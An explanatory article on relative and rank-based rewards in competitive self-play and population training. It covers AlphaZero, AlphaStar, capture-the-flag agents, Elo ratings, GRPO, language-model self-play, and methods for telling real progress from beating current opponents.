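# Relative and rank-based rewards in competitive self-play and population training

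## How agents learn by competing with each other

Competitive training teaches software agents by having them play against one another. Each agent earns a *relative reward*, which depends on how well it does compared with the others, whereas most machine learning rewards an agent for reaching a standard fixed beforehand. If only the order of finish counts, and not the gaps between finishers, the reward is also *rank-based*. In chess, for example, a checkmate on move 20 earns the same point as one on move 80.

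Programs trained this way have defeated a champion chess engine and the human world champions of a video game, and developers now apply the method to language models. The method also has problems of its own, mostly because an agent can learn to beat its current opponents without learning to play well.

### Why use opponents

Most of the agents discussed here learn by reinforcement learning. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number (the reward) and a new state. Its rule for picking actions is called its policy. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to more reward more probable. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward over time.

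The designer has to specify that reward. This is easy for a maze, where the designer can reward the agent for getting out. For a war game or a wrestling match, the designer would need a formula for good play, and the agent will exploit whatever the formula leaves out. If the agent trains against an opponent, the designer only has to check who won.

An agent can also run out of things to learn from a fixed task. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitaire version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and an agent that has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who takes turns with the first and places white stones, produces Go, which has occupied people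 for millennia. The rules are nearly the same, but every improvement by one player now creates a new problem for the other. Leibo and colleagues coined the word "autocurriculum" for this self-generated sequence of challenges.

The same effect appears in agents with simulated bodies. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) put pairs of agents into a sumo ring and gave the winner +1000, the loser −1000, and both −1000 for a draw. Across sumo and three similar contests, the agents learned to tackle, duck, block and fool their opponents, though the reward had no term for any of these skills. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, an account of the same experiments, reports that a sumo agent also stayed upright in simulated wind it had never encountered in training, while agents that had only learned to walk fell over immediately.

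Bansal and colleagues attribute the success to agents facing opponents of about their own level, which gives them the right challenge however skilled they are. This holds only while the two sides stay evenly matched, which nothing guarantees. The team also still used a hand-written reward early on, because a simulated humanoid that moves at random almost never wins a bout to learn from. They rewarded agents for things like standing and moving forward during roughly the first 10 to 15% of training, fading this reward out as the competitive reward took over.

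### One round of training

Competitive training comes in four main forms, which differ in who meets whom and in how the results change the players.

In *self-play*, an agent trains by competing against copies or earlier versions of itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, learns this way. One neural network plays both sides. In each position it proposes moves and estimates the likely result, and a search through possible continuations improves on the proposed moves. The finished game is scored −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. The program then adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual outcome and its proposed moves closer to those produced by the search. AlphaZero always uses the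 latest network to generate new games. In its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, the best player so far generated all the games, and a newer player replaced it only after winning 55% of the games between them.

An evolutionary algorithm improves a population of candidates through selection. It gives each candidate a score, called its fitness, then discards the weak ones and fills the next generation with altered copies of the strong ones. A *co-evolutionary algorithm* bases fitness on contests against other evolving individuals instead of the usual fixed test.

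With one population, each individual plays some or all of the others, and the program records its wins or average score. The high scorers become parents, and their offspring, which have random mutations and often a mixture of two parents' traits, form the next generation. With two populations, individuals play only members of the other population, and selection happens separately within each. This suits contests in which the two sides have different tasks, such as programs against test cases designed to break them. Bansal and colleagues point to 2004 work by Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen, who evolved both the connection strengths and the structure of neural networks, with competition as the measure of fitness.

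Reinforcement learning can also use a population. In *population training*, several agents learn at once by competing with each other. Each agent updates its own policy after its games, so none has to be eliminated. Zhang and colleagues describe how DeepMind's FTW agent learned a capture-the-flag video game this way, drawing its teammates and opponents from a population of policies trained in parallel.

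A *league* is a population that mixes agents still learning with frozen earlier versions, under rules for who plays whom. The best-known league trained AlphaStar, the program Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. At the start of each round, a coordinating program draws an opponent for each learner from a mixture specific to that learner. The result of their game goes into a running table of how often each player beats each other player, and the learner updates its policy from the game. Periodically, the system adds a frozen copy of the learner to the league, so the pool of possible opponents grows.

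Zhang and colleagues show that a single table can describe nearly all of these schemes. Each row belongs to one learner and holds the probability that it trains against each possible opponent. In the simplest form of self-play, the tenth version of an agent trains only against the ninth, so its row has a 1 for version nine and zeros elsewhere. In *fictitious self-play*, it trains against all earlier versions with equal probability, so each of the nine gets 1/9. In a population of N agents that meet at random, every entry is 1/N. In a league, the entries can depend on past results, so that a learner meets opponents it struggles against more often than those it always beats. Much of the research on competitive training concerns how to choose these probabilities.

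### Best responses, equilibria and circles

Game theory has terms for describing what such training can and cannot achieve. In a *zero-sum game*, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one side wins, the other loses. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 points a game, while always playing rock earns 0 and always playing scissors loses 0.25. Paper is the best response to this opponent, but it isn't necessarily good against others. Anyone who notices that a player always plays paper can beat them by playing scissors.

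A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random a third of the time. Against such an opponent, every move wins, loses and draws a third of the time each, for an average result of zero, so neither player gains by switching. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can push an equilibrium strategy's average result below the value of the game, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. This makes an equilibrium a natural target for training, although Zhang and colleagues note that computing one is generally intractable in complex games.

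Whether "better" has a plain meaning depends on whether the game is *transitive*, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The strategies in a transitive game can be ranked from weakest to strongest, so an agent that keeps beating its latest opponent must be improving. A game is *non-transitive* if it contains a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors consists entirely of such a cycle. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), real-world games tend to have both transitive and cyclic parts.

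Circles also occur in serious play. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes one among three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo that relied on a network for judging positions, another that relied on a network for choosing moves, and an older program, Zen. The position-judging version won 70% of its games against the move-choosing version, which won all of its games against Zen. Zen won 60% of its games against the position-judging version, so none of the three is clearly the strongest.

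### The Elo rating

A network that plays itself wins as often as it loses, however good it becomes, so developers need some other way to follow its progress. The usual choice is the *Elo rating*, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Each player has a single number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the probability that one beats the other. If A has rating a and B has rating b, then

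P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Suppose A is rated 1700 and B is rated 1500. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so the probability that A wins is 1/1.316, or 76%. Equal ratings give 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. For the same reason, a rating has no meaning outside the pool of players that produced it.

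After each game, both ratings change by the gap between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted probability of winning, multiplied by a constant, commonly 16 or 32. With a constant of 32, A gains about 8 points for the expected win over B but loses about 24 if B wins. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Over many games, the ratings settle where each player's total predicted wins match its total actual wins.

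Elo ratings can match each player's total results while mispredicting results against particular opponents. Because each player has a single rating, the players must be ranked from weakest to strongest. If A has a 76% chance against B, and B has a 76% chance against C, then A is rated 400 points above C and the formula gives it a 91% chance, regardless of how A actually does against C. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so the predicted chance for every pairing is 50%, although paper always beats rock. For the three Go programs, Balduzzi and colleagues found that Elo ratings gave the move-choosing version of AlphaGo a 59% chance of beating the position-judging version, but it won only 30% of their games. Elo summarises results fairly well when players can mostly be ranked in order of strength, but poorly when cycles like rock, paper, scissors matter. A developer cannot tell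 from a rising rating alone which kind of game the agents are playing.

### From backgammon to language models

TD-Gammon, an IBM program from 1992 (DeepMind, *AlphaStar*, 2019), learned backgammon by self-play well enough to compete with human experts. In 2017, AlphaZero started from random play and reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. Silver and colleagues report that it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the reigning champion chess engine. OpenAI Five beat the world champions of the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). Later that year, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top league of human players, with all three races in the strategy game StarCraft II, which put it above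 99.8% of ranked players.

Language models now train in the same way. The simplest version applies the board-game method to text. In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), one model plays both sides of a conversation, with a different role prompt for each side, and receives a reward only at the end.

Developers hope that practice at such games will improve general reasoning, and some evidence supports this. *GameSmith* (2026) used a language model to write new two-player zero-sum games, 336 checked variants in all, and trained a small model on them. The small model's average score over 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 64.9. Imitating games that a larger model had played against itself accounted for 17 points of the gain, and the small model's own self-play added the last 2.4.

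Another version, *proposer-solver training*, has no game. One model writes tasks and another, or the same one, tries to solve them. *SPADE* (2026) describes a system called Self-Questioning Language Models, which starts from only a topic and rewards the proposer for problems that the solver gets right some of the time but not always. Here too the proposer's reward depends on how another learner does, and the difficulty is supposed to rise with the solver's skill. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) lists half a dozen recent frameworks in which models propose, solve and check their own tasks without outside training data.

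### Five ways it fails

Whatever the agents are, board-game networks or language models, their training is open to the same five failures.

- Cycling: the agent returns to strategies it abandoned earlier, so that each change beats the current opponent without lasting improvement.
- Forgetting: the agent loses the ability to beat opponents that it could beat before.
- Disengagement: one side wins, or loses, nearly every contest, and the learning signal disappears.
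- Collusion: competing learners settle into a stable arrangement in which all of them score acceptably and none has to improve.
- Spite: an agent harms another at no gain, or even at a cost, to its own absolute result.

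## What is rewarded: wins, margins, ranks and ratings

To train agents through competition, a designer has to turn the result of a game into a numerical reward for each player. Several methods do this, and each keeps different information about the result. Suppose four players, A, B, C and D, finish a game with 100, 90, 10 and 0 points.

### Scoring the same game in different ways

The simplest reward is *win or loss*. A player with score s_i facing an opponent with score s_j receives +1 if s_i is higher, 0 if the scores are equal and −1 if s_i is lower. AlphaZero learned chess from this signal. With more than two players, the designer can compare each player with every other and average the results. In a four-player game, a player that outscores all three rivals gets +1, and a player that outscores two and trails one gets (1 + 1 − 1)/3 ≈ +0.33.

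The *margin*, s_i − s_j, also records by how much a player won. Averaging a player's margins over all its rivals gives its *own score minus the mean of the others*. With n players, this is

r_i = s_i − (sum of the other players' scores) / (n − 1)

Player A's reward is its own score minus the average of the other players' scores, or 100 − (90 + 10 + 0)/3 = 66.7. The players' rewards add up to zero whatever the scores, so this rule makes any game zero-sum. OpenAI Five's developers used a team version, subtracting the enemy team's reward from each agent's own.

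A reward for *finishing place* uses only the order. A player in k-th place can receive

r_i = (n + 1 − 2k) / (n − 1)

which runs in even steps from +1 for first place to −1 for last. Without ties, these are the same numbers as the averaged wins and losses, because the player in k-th place has beaten n − k rivals and lost to k − 1. The steps needn't be even. Under *winner takes all*, first place earns 1 and every other place earns 0.

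A *rating* sums up many games in one number. Suppose all four players start at 1,000 Elo points, with an update constant of 32, and we treat their scores as the results of six pairwise games. The Elo formula predicts 1.5 wins for A. A won all 3 of its games, so it gains 32 × (3 − 1.5) = 48 points.

| Reward | A (100) | B (90) | C (10) | D (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss, averaged | +1 | +0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |
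| Margin over each rival | +10, +90, +100 | −10, +80, +90 | −90, −80, +10 | −100, −90, −10 |
| Own score minus mean of others | +66.7 | +53.3 | −53.3 | −66.7 |
| Finishing place, even steps | +1 | +0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Winner takes all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elo rating after one round | 1,048 | 1,016 | 984 | 952 |

None of these rewards depends on the general level of play. If every player had scored 1,000 points more, no number in the table would change, so four experts playing each other can earn the same rewards as four beginners playing each other.

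Margins preserve the gaps between players' scores, so they show that B nearly caught A and that C was far behind both. Averaging the margins loses some of this information. B would also get 53.3 if its rivals had scored 37, 37 and 36, although it would then have won the game. Wins, places and ratings discard the size of the gaps. By these measures, B is as far below A as C is below B, though the first gap is 10 points and the second is 80, and C would earn nothing extra by improving from 10 points to 89.

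### What ranks ignore

Rank-based rewards stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. Squaring the four scores gives 10,000, 8,100, 100 and 0. A's margin over B grows from 10 to 1,900, but all four places stay the same, so the rewards do too. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how much a point is worth, and one extremely high score can't dominate the rewards.

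This holds for ranks within a single game. It can fail if the designer averages scores over several games before ranking them. A player that alternates between 0 and 100 averages 50 and ranks below one that always scores 60. If the scores are squared first, the first player averages 5,000 and the second 3,600, so the order reverses.

Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019) note in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* that agents rewarded only for winning, whatever the margin, often make slack moves once victory looks certain, and occasionally fail to win. A designer can add a bonus for the margin m, so that a win earns 1 + γm, but must then choose γ, which sets how much risk a bigger win is worth.

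Schmidt and colleagues rank each game among recent games, so they don't have to choose γ. If a player's outcome is better than a fraction f of recent outcomes for its side, the player receives 2f − 1. The designer only has to state which outcomes are better, for instance that a quick win is better than a slow one. The reward for a given outcome changes during training, so a win in 15 moves receives less once most wins take 11. Their network therefore predicts the outcome itself, and the program then looks up that outcome's current reward.

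One experiment compared three rewards in a small game in which two chess kings race to opposite ends of a 3-by-9 board. Agents trained only on wins were slow to unlearn moves that ran out the clock against a perfect player, and never learned to resist as long as possible in lost positions. Agents given a hand-tuned bonus for speed learned quickly, but the bonus matched the measure used to grade them. Agents given a ranked reward started more slowly but also learned to play well, without that tuning. The game is tiny, so these results are weak evidence about Go or chess.

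### Why winner-takes-all rewards risk

Suppose ten players can each score 60 for certain. With ties broken at random, each has a 10% chance of first place. One player switches to a gamble that scores 100 30% of the time and 0 otherwise. Its average score halves to 30, but its chance of coming first triples to 30%. Place rewards that fall in even steps from 1 for first to −1 for last would discourage the switch, since the gambler would average 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, compared with 0 if all ten tie.

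If the other nine players follow, everyone's chance of winning returns to 10%, but the average score is half what it was. Nobody gains by returning to safe play, because a lone safe player comes first only if all nine gamblers fail, which has a probability of 0.7^9, or 4%. Against safe opponents, the gamble raises a player's chance of winning only in games with four or more players. In a two-player game, it would cut that chance from 50% to 30%.

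In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld raises the same problem for tournaments between programs. Oesterheld would prefer to pay entrants in proportion to their points, but this would pay people just for entering, and the prestige would still go to the top places. Rank rewards also give players a reason to lower their rivals' scores, which is a separate problem from risk.

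Economists have studied the effect in contests between people. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, modelled contestants who choose their effort and their risk, and found that a standard tournament leads to too much risk and too little effort. Giving the top prize to the most moderate result can reduce risk and increase effort. Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Winning ways*, let contestants choose any distribution of non-negative results with a fixed average. In their model, winner-takes-all produces the widest spread, with a few very high results and many low ones, while rewarding everyone except the last produces the narrowest. Their laboratory experiment with human subjects largely matched these predictions.

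Organisers sometimes want a wide spread of scores. Fang and colleagues give the example of a design contest in which only the best entry goes into production. In the ten-player game, the top score is 60 if everyone plays safe, but if everyone gambles there is a 97% chance that it is 100. In training, though, the developer keeps the strategy and not the lucky score, so copying whichever agent came first will often mean copying a gambler. The developer could detect this from pairwise results, because a gambler loses 70% of its games against a safe player.

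### Updating, selecting and reporting

Developers can use competitive results to update an agent's policy after a game, to decide which agents to copy or discard, and to calculate a rating for publication. AlphaGo Zero, for example, updated its network on wins and losses, used a 55% win-rate threshold to choose the player that generated its games, and had a published Elo rating. Saying that such a program "maximises its Elo" confuses these uses.

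DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents used a different measure for each purpose. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) describe them in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. In this version of the video game Quake III Arena, two teams of two have five minutes to steal each other's flag and carry it home as often as possible. The maps vary from game to game, and agents see only the pixels on their own screen. It is hard to tell from a win or loss which of the thousands of actions before it mattered, and an agent trained by self-play on that signal alone learned nothing.

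They therefore gave each agent an internal reward, with its own table of values for the 13 kinds of events the game registers, such as picking up a flag or getting tagged while carrying one. Reinforcement learning updated the agent's policy to maximize this reward. This update did not compare the agent with its rivals. Competition came in through selection, using a method called *population-based training*.

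1. Thirty agents trained at the same time. For each game, the program drew one agent at random and preferred companions and opponents of similar skill, so that the result was uncertain beforehand.
2. The results updated an Elo rating for each agent. A team's rating was the sum of its members' ratings.
3. From time to time, the program compared an agent with another from the population and estimated how a team of two copies of the first would do against two copies of the second. A 50-point difference between the agents becomes 100 points between the teams, or a 64% chance for the stronger.
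4. If an agent's estimated chance was below 70%, the losing agent copied the better one's policy, internal rewards and learning settings.
5. The copy then varied what it had inherited, changing each value by 20% up or down with a probability of 5%. It played 1,000 games before it could change again.

An agent whose internal rewards led it to chase points without winning would tend to disappear. The designers needed to know only which agents won, not how much a flag should be worth.

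Jaderberg and colleagues based the published rating on separate tournaments on unseen maps with scripted bots and 40 human players. The trained agents rated well above strong humans, and two of them captured on average 16 more flags per game than two humans. Self-play agents that used the game's standard point values levelled off below strong human players. The full agent also had a population to train in and a more elaborate memory, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the evolved rewards.

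*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to simulated two-a-side football, with 32 agents. An agent became a candidate for replacement when its expected win rate against another fell below 47%. Over training, the evolved rewards shifted from simple, short-term individual rewards towards the result of the match, and the agents went from chasing the ball to coordinating with a teammate. A threshold so close to 50% would be risky with noisy ratings. In the four-player example, B has an estimated 45% chance against A after one round, which would already make B a candidate for replacement. Liu and colleagues used an update constant of only 0.1 because single results depended so much on luck.

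### Two methods that resemble competition

Some training methods compare results without any contest between agents. The practical test is whether one participant's actions can change another's score.

*Ranked Reward*, by Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018), recreates the even matches of self-play in single-player problems. They trained an agent to pack boxes into the smallest possible container, with a raw score that reaches 1 for a perfect cube. The program stores the scores of the agent's last 250 games and sets a threshold at a chosen percentile, such as the 75th. The agent receives +1 for beating the threshold and −1 for falling short. A tie earns +1 or −1 at random, because a guaranteed +1 would let the agent stop improving. A perfect packing always earns +1.

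This beat the same algorithm trained on the raw score. A perfect packing earned a raw score of 1.0 and the next best earned 0.96, which may have been too small a difference to learn from. The 75th percentile worked best when training on ten boxes, while the 50th did better on larger problems.

The agent's "opponent" here is a threshold based on its own past scores rather than a player that can adapt to it. All scores lie on one fixed scale, so an agent that keeps beating its past results is getting better at packing boxes. In a competitive game, repeatedly beating rivals doesn't guarantee that a player is improving. An agent may still fall below the threshold through bad luck, if it draws a hard set of boxes. Laterre and colleagues consider the method suited to problems of roughly equal difficulty.

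Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the other look-alike. It comes from the DeepSeekMath project, and DeepSeek later used it at larger scale to train its R1 reasoning model, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. A language model writes a group of answers to one question, and a checker or a reward model scores each answer. Every answer then receives an *advantage*, a number that tells the training algorithm how strongly to encourage or discourage it:

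advantage_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. For scores of 100, 90, 10 and 0, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 45.3, so the advantages are +1.10, +0.88, −0.88 and −1.10. Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. Squaring these scores keeps their order but changes the advantages, so GRPO is not rank-based in general. It is rank-based in groups of two, where the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1 however far apart their scores are. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives this result.

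The model writes each answer without seeing the others, and no answer can lower another's score, so the answers are not competing, even though the formula looks like a contest. The group mean is a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected result, and subtracting it reduces the noise in training without changing which answers are best. Dividing by the standard deviation gives some questions more weight than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that questions with nearly all answers right, or nearly all wrong, get larger advantages. If one answer in eight is correct, it receives +2.65, but if four are, each correct answer receives +1.

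### How much language models gain from competing

Language models that play games against themselves are competing, since each move changes what the opponent can achieve. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a trading game. A single model plays both sides, and each side receives +1, 0 or −1 at the end. The two rewards average zero however well the model plays, so the training algorithm has to treat each side's result separately.

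The sides are also often unequal. In noughts and crosses, moving first makes it easier to win, and without a correction the model would get credit for that. SPIRAL keeps a running average b of past results for each game and role, and subtracts it from the result R to get the advantage, R − b. If the first player averages +0.4, a win from that seat counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. For the second player, who averages −0.4, a win counts as +1.4 and a loss as −0.6. Without these role-specific baselines, the model's written reasoning before its moves gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

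With the baselines, self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Models that had already had more training gained much less from self-play. An instruction-tuned Llama model gained 2.0 points, and a model that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.4.

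The best evidence that an improving opponent matters comes from experiments that replace it with a fixed one. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a model against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. They conclude that the model was exploiting a fixed opponent's weaknesses. *MARSHAL* (2025) likewise found that models trained against fixed expert opponents did much worse on games outside their training. Self-play does not guarantee transfer either. *Stratagem* (2026) warns that a model may win by relying on rules such as "King beats Queen", which are useless outside the card game.

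*GameSmith* allows a more exact accounting because its model was trained in two separate stages, first by imitating a larger model's games (*distillation*) and then by self-play. With hundreds of game variants, each of SPIRAL's separate running averages covered too few games to be reliable. GameSmith's baseline, CRAB, mixes the average of other recent plays of the same game with a prediction based on all the games. The main runs weighted the two equally, so an average of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.1 would give a baseline of 0.3. The table shows mean scores over 13 reasoning benchmarks.

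| Model | Before training | After distillation | Self-play, SPIRAL's baseline | Self-play, CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

On Qwen3-4B-Base, self-play supplied 2.4 points, about an eighth of the total gain. With SPIRAL's baseline it added only 0.2 points, so most of the 2.4 depended on how the algorithm processed the wins and losses. The 2.4 points also include any gain that the same amount of practice against a fixed opponent would have produced. The comparison also favours self-play, because the self-play scores come from selected checkpoints and the distillation scores from the end of training.

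The games contributed little in the first stage too. The student mostly learned how its stronger teacher reasons. It still reached 60.8 when the same teacher's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems replaced the games. When it trained on the games without the teacher's written reasoning, its score dropped to 28.8, far below where it had started.

Self-play did not make the model much stronger at the games either. Against an instruction-tuned model of the same size, on variants it had never trained on, it won 39.7% of best-of-three series after distillation and 42.5% after self-play. GameSmith's variety helped keep results informative by limiting draws, which give both sides the same reward of zero. On SPIRAL's three games, draws rose from 7% to 25% of all games as the small Qwen model trained. On GameSmith's larger collection, with CRAB, draws fell from 7% to 5%.

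## Telling general improvement from beating current opponents

An agent that plays against copies of itself has an average win rate of 50%, whether it is improving, has stopped learning or is getting worse. Researchers call this the *Red Queen problem*, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The term follows Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller's 1995 work on measuring progress despite the problem.

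Scores are also ambiguous when two separate populations train against each other. If simulated predators start catching more prey, the predators may have become faster or the prey slower. If the catch rate stays flat, both sides may have improved a great deal. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless", because each point is measured against different opponents.

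### Local, historical and global progress

Suppose agent A beats everyone except Z, and Z beats nobody except A. Z wins their direct contest, but few designers would rather have Z. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, uses this case to argue that one agent can be better than another only with respect to some set of opponents. Different sets give three kinds of progress:

- *Local progress* is doing better against current opponents.
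- *Historical progress* is doing better against opponents from earlier in training.
- *Global progress* is doing better against all possible opponents.

An agent can easily get better at beating its current opponent without improving in general. Suppose a learner's opponent in rock-paper-scissors has played rock, then scissors, and now plays paper. The learner has been playing rock, which beat scissors but loses to paper, so it switches to scissors, which beats paper but would lose to the opponent's earlier rock.

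| Average score against | Learner plays rock | Learner plays scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Current opponent (paper) | −1 | +1 |
| Earlier opponents (rock and scissors) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| All three moves | 0 | 0 |

The switch is local progress, but the learner now does worse against its earlier opponents and no better overall.

Whether a change counts as global progress also depends on how the designer combines results against different opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock and choosing each move equally often both average 0 against the three moves, but an opponent who always plays paper beats constant rock every time. Switching from constant rock to the even mixture is therefore global progress if the designer cares about the worst case, but not if they care about the average.

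### Replaying matches against the past

Cliff and Miller's remedy was to hold matches between generations, which is easy with stored programs. After training, the champion of each generation plays the opposing champions of its own generation and all earlier ones. A *Current Individual against Ancestral Opponents* (CIAO) plot shows each result as a shaded cell in a triangular grid. Steady progress should produce a smooth gradation, with the biggest wins against the oldest opponents. Regular cycling should produce diagonal stripes, because champions beat recent opponents but lose to those from a few generations further back.

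Real plots rarely look like either. Of 22 published examples, Cartlidge and Bullock classed 8 as showing progress, 4 as nearly uniform and 10 as "tartan", an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles. None had regular stripes. Some researchers had interpreted tartan as evidence of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock tested that interpretation on two evolving populations of rock-paper-scissors players.

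They first gave each player three numbers, the probabilities of its three moves. The populations went through a full cycle about every 40 generations, and the plot had stripes. They then used small programs that reacted to the opponent's moves. These populations cycled irregularly, and the plot was tartan. When they switched off selection so that the programs changed at random, the plot was tartan again. A tartan plot therefore doesn't show whether populations are cycling or drifting. A record of the champions' favourite moves does show this, because with selection, one population's turn to rock always led the other to paper, while under drift the moves followed no clear sequence.

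A *master tournament* fills in the rest of the grid by also playing champions against opponents from later generations. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) treats beating these opponents as some evidence of global progress, because an agent can't have trained against them. The grid also shows lost abilities, where a champion loses to an opponent that its predecessors could beat.

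The number of matches in a full tournament grows with the square of the number of generations. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved creatures made of blocks that competed for control of a cube. A full tournament over their 500 generations would have taken 250,000 matches, so they used only every tenth generation. This took 2,500 matches and still showed the long-term trends, though it could miss brief setbacks.

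Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen's *dominance tournament* takes even less computation. It adds a champion to its list only if the champion beats every agent already there. A growing list is a sign of progress, but an earlier agent that never made the list may still beat the newest member.

Developers who want a single number can use an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, as AlphaStar's team did. An agent that wins 95% of its games against 19 past versions and none against a twentieth averages about 90%, but its minimum is 0%. The minimum reveals the lost ability, but it is unreliable with few games. If an agent has a 70% chance of beating each of 100 past versions and plays each one ten times, there is about a two-in-three chance that it will win three or fewer games against at least one of them.

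All these methods take their opponents from a single training run. If no agent in that run ever tried a particular attack, the results can't reveal a weakness to it.

### Opponents from outside the run

In a *cross-test*, the best agents from several independent runs play the best opponents from other runs. Different runs reach different strategies by chance, so an agent that has only adapted to its own rivals should do badly.

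Comparing runs this way can overturn a conclusion drawn from one run's history. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who evolved predators and prey with and without an *archive*, a store of past champions kept as opponents. Agents evolved with the archive made more historical progress, meaning they were better at beating their ancestors' opponents. But in some conditions they made less global progress and lost to agents evolved without it.

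Cross-tests can also miss weaknesses. Runs that use the same learning algorithm and network design may share a weakness, and then none of them will produce an opponent that exposes it in the others.

Developers can also keep a fixed set of opponents out of training, like the scripted bots that DeepMind used to test its capture-the-flag agents. Because these *held-out opponents* don't change, scores from different stages of training are comparable. Once the agent wins every game, the test can no longer show improvement. Before then, a rising score may only mean that the agent has improved against a few styles of play. Developers who repeatedly keep whichever version scores best also indirectly fit the agent to the test.

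### Training an attacker

A strategy's *exploitability* is how much an opponent trained specifically against it can win. In a symmetric zero-sum game, this is the average score of the best response. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper wins every game, and choosing evenly at random has an exploitability of 0. Unlike a win rate in self-play, exploitability can show improvement, because it doesn't depend on which opponents the agent is training with.

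Calculating exploitability exactly means working through the whole game. This is barely feasible for two-player limit poker, which has about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10^170. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) estimates it by freezing the agent and training a new attacker against it. Because the frozen agent is part of the attacker's environment, ordinary reinforcement learning works. In two games small enough to calculate the exact answer, neural-network attackers won 86% to 97% of the maximum possible.

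The experiments also showed that a head-to-head result can understate how exploitable an agent is. In Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, a player close to Nash equilibrium won an average of 0.72 points a game from an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. A best response to that agent would have won about 2.4. An equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes, so a narrow loss to one is weak evidence of strength.

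A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is, because a better attacker might win more. In chess, Timbers and colleagues could exploit an early version of their own AlphaZero-style agent, but not later ones. The later agent was still far from perfect. Its network couldn't beat Stockfish's lowest level without search, and with search the agent beat level 5 but nothing higher. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Against a much stronger Go agent, their attacker found a reliable way to win.

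Exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong players from weak ones. A strong chess player with one hidden weakness and a player that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, since each loses every game to its best response. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to exploit the agent. Their Go attacker took longer to succeed when the agent could search more moves ahead.

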